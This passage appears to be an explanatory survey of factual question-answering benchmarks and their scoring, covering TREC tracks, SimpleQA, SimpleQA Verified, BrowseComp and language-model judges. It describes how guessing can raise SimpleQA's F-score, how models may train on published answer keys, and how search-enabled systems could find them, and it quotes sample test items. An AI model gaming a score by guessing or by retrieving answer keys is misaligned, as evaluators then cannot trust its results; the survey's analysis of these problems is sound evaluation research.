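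TREC's answer patterns of 1999 were too lenient, accepting strings that the assessors had rejected. Kamalloo and colleagues found that the patterns for 444 questions from 2002 were too strict and scored systems about 10 points too low on average. Under these patterns, Language Computer Corporation's 2002 system beat every modern one. Human judges ranked InstructGPT first, with 92 percent, about three points ahead of the 2002 system. The systems that searched the old news articles with neural networks were still about 20 points behind the 2002 system. InstructGPT had one advantage, because it did not have to find a supporting article, as the 2002 system did.

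### SimpleQA and the price of a guess

One way to make answers easy to grade is to choose the questions carefully. OpenAI's SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The people who wrote them had to follow several rules:

- The question has one indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" fails, because both Chicago and a law firm would do, so the writer has to ask "which city".
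- The answer will not change over time.
- A web page supports the answer, and a second person who has not seen the answer arrives at the same one.
- At least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models is wrong.

A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions. Wei and colleagues estimated from the mismatches that about 3 percent of the questions are faulty.

A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades. The headline score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. If C is the number correct, A the number attempted and N the total, this simplifies to:

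F = 2C / (N + A)

Declining to answer keeps A, the number of questions attempted, small, so a model scores higher by declining than by answering wrongly. But this incentive is weak, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge a loophole that the researcher Adam Kalai had pointed out. One more guess with probability p of being right adds 2p on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is more than half of F.

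A model that attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 36 right has F = 72/180 = 0.40. If it also guesses at the other 20, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time, it should get 5 more right and 15 more wrong, which raises F to 82/200 = 0.41.

Subtracting points for wrong answers, as *Jeopardy!* does, discourages guessing at low confidence. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90 percent. Wei and colleagues described this scheme but did not adopt it, because someone would have to choose the size of the penalty.

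### SimpleQA Verified

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google found many problems with SimpleQA. It has 119 questions asking when Colombian municipalities were founded, a third of its answers are dates, and some answers are wrong. For *SimpleQA Verified*, the researchers removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, checked conflicting sources and gave numerical answers an acceptable range, so that 8,333 UN volunteers counts as correct where the key has 8,282. They also dropped 809 questions whose sources were on websites that restrict AI companies' crawlers. This left 1,073 questions, which they cut to 1,000 by discarding some that leading models all got right.

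Haas and colleagues tested 13 models without search tools. The share of wrong answers and the last column below, which subtracts one mark for each wrong answer, are calculated from their figures.

| Model, September 2025 | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 7.2 |
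| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | 39.9 | −19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 |

GPT-4.1 is well ahead of Claude Opus 4 on the official score, but far behind it if a mark is deducted for each error. When Claude Opus 4 answered, it was right 54 percent of the time, almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparisons of models on this test should use the separate columns, because the F-score alone does not distinguish greater knowledge from more frequent guessing.

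Newer models have since replaced all of these. In September 2025 the test separated models clearly, with F scores from 11.1 to 55.6. Models with search tools scored nearly perfectly, so the test is not useful for evaluating systems that can look things up.

SimpleQA also rests on the assumption that accuracy in short answers is related to accuracy elsewhere, which Wei and colleagues left as an open question. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 16 models with 600 queries, asking for the same facts singly and as part of a longer request. The answers did not reliably match. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, then get it wrong in an account of his life. A correct answer also tended to lead to more correct answers, and an incorrect one to more errors.

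### BrowseComp

OpenAI's BrowseComp tests systems that can search the web, so an obscure fact is no longer enough to make a question hard. Its answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a question writer might start with a little-known 1970s novel and ask for its title, given only that its author taught chemistry and its publisher had once been a mayor. Checking a proposed title takes a few searches, but finding it from the clues could take hundreds, because no single search combines them.

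The writer of such a question starts from the answer. The test therefore measures persistence and skill in searching, and its questions hardly resemble what people ask a search engine. Each question is also supposed to have only one answer, but while the writer can confirm that the chosen answer matches every clue, it is hard to rule out another that does too.

### TREC returns to long answers

Neither test covers questions that need a few paragraphs in reply. In 2024 TREC added a retrieval-augmented generation track for these questions. The track revived the method NIST used to grade answers to definition questions in 2003, which checks each answer for "nuggets", or individual facts.

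For the TREC 2024 RAG Track, the organisers took 301 questions from Bing's logs, including "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast" and "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". A system had to search 113 million passages from web pages and write an answer of up to 400 words, citing passages for each sentence. The organisers also supplied 100 passages for each question, which teams could use if they did not want to build a search engine. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* reports that teams that did their own searching did not generally do better.

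Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe a program called AutoNuggetizer that can do the assessors' work with a language model, GPT-4o:

1. Another program, also built on a language model, picks out the passages that are relevant to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads these ten at a time and keeps revising a list of up to 30 nuggets, each no longer than 12 words.
3. It labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the top 20.
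4. It reads each system's answer and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.

The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. Unlike the 2003 score, it does not penalize length below the 400-word limit.

The question about African rulers shows how much a score can depend on who writes the list of nuggets. The program listed nine vital nuggets and marked four as supported by a sample answer, for a score of 4/9, or 0.44. A NIST assessor edited a list drafted by the model, ended up with six vital nuggets, and found one of them in the same answer, for a score of 0.17. The program and the assessor also disagreed about whether the answer supported a nugget on both lists, that the rulers moved captives to coastal slave forts. The answer mentions the coast but no forts.

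### Language models as judges

Single answers like this one are where the automatic scores are weakest. Averaged over many questions, they hold up much better. Pradeep and colleagues compared the program with NIST's assessors on 45 sets of submitted answers, called runs:

| What people did | Questions | Tau for the ranking of runs | Average tau within one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the model's nuggets, matched them by hand | 36 | 0.887 | 0.490 |
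| Wrote the nuggets themselves, matched them by hand | 20 | 0.727 | between 0.36 and 0.54 |

The 45 runs form 990 pairs, so a tau of 0.887 means that the program and the assessors ordered about 56 pairs differently, and a tau of 0.727 means about 135. Pradeep and colleagues consider 0.887 high enough to validate a measure by the usual standards of search research. In 1999, rankings based on different human assessors agreed more closely, with a tau of about 0.96, but those assessors judged short factual answers and did not have to decide what a good answer should contain.

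The first row may also make the program look better than it is, because the assessors began with the model's own draft. Pradeep and colleagues suspect this too. When they cut the first comparison to 20 questions to match the second, its tau was still 0.826.

The main argument for automatic judging is that it saves assessors time. Writing nuggets from scratch took an assessor about two and a half hours per question, while editing the model's list took about one. People fully judged only 56 of the 301 questions, and the program judged them all. Partial automation worked better than full automation. When people settled the nuggets and the model only matched them, the average tau within a question rose from 0.490 to 0.662.

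Ian Soboroff, who helped coordinate the assessors' work at NIST, has argued against letting language models make TREC's relevance judgements. One general objection is that the model's ability limits what the evaluation can measure, because a system that correctly finds something the model would misjudge is marked down. Another is that a judge may favour text written by a model like itself. In the 2025 track, for example, GPT-4.1 matched the nuggets, and the run with the highest score on automatically written nuggets had "gpt41" in its name. This is not evidence of bias, but bias cannot be ruled out, because the run was not among the 20 whose nuggets assessors matched by hand.

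The 2025 track used longer questions and relied more on models. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes 105 "narratives" of two or three sentences each. A program wrote them from groups of related search queries because collecting real narratives would have taken too long. One is about the effect of sport on society, including pay, inclusion, business and equipment. NIST's assessors judged 22 of the narratives.

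In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the human assessors about which nuggets an answer supported. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores than the assessors did to all 20 runs that they had also matched by hand, using the same nuggets. The best run got 0.39 from the assessors and 0.48 from the model. Scores from different years' judges therefore cannot be compared directly, even when each judge ranks the systems sensibly.

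In a separate test, Upadhyay and colleagues had models grade the relevance of passages from 0 to 4. The best entry matched the assessor's grade 34 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Yet rankings of search systems based on the models' grades were similar to those based on people's. This could happen if the errors were spread fairly evenly over the systems and so canceled out in the averages. The 34 percent figure is hard to interpret because two people using a five-point scale would also disagree often.

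The track also checked citations. An assessor compared each sentence with the first passage it cited and gave 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support or no citation. The run with the best content score averaged only 0.36 for support. The run with the best support score, 0.84, had the worst content score of the 20 runs, 0.06, which shows that a system can cite accurately while writing very little of use.

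The results support a limited role for model judges. They are good at deciding whether a short answer matches a reference, as SimpleQA's grader does, and fairly good at ranking systems over dozens of questions. They are much less reliable at judging a single long answer. Kamalloo and colleagues found the same weakness in 2023. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of 47 answers that contained unsupported claims, while GPT-4 accepted only nine.

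### Test questions in the training data

Near-copies of training questions in the test sets had already inflated scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Large language models are trained on much of the public web, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data.

A closed-book test requires some overlap between a model's training data and the facts being tested. A model cannot reliably give the year when Tipacoque in Colombia became a municipality unless the date appeared in its training data. The score becomes misleading when the training data included the test question together with its answer, because the model may then answer correctly about Tipacoque but not about similar towns. OpenAI published SimpleQA's questions and answers in 2024, and Google published a cleaned version in 2025, so any later model may have trained on them. Ten months after SimpleQA came out, the best model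 scored about 55 percent on it, which is some evidence that no model had memorised the list, although some of those models may have finished training too early to have included it.

InstructGPT's high scores on the 2002 TREC questions raise the same doubt. Kamalloo and colleagues chose that test partly because the old news articles were unlikely to be in the training data, but the questions had been public for about 20 years.

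New questions are the best protection against test questions appearing in a model's training data. EfficientQA kept its test set hidden, and the 2024 TREC track compiled its questions in late July, close to the submission deadline. The organisers thought the web passages were probably in the models' training data anyway. A system could therefore answer from memory and then look for a passage to cite, as some earlier TREC systems had done with answers from the web. The low citation scores in 2025 are consistent with this, but careless citing could also explain them.

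A system that can search the live web can also find a benchmark's published answer key, and readers cannot tell from its score alone whether it did.
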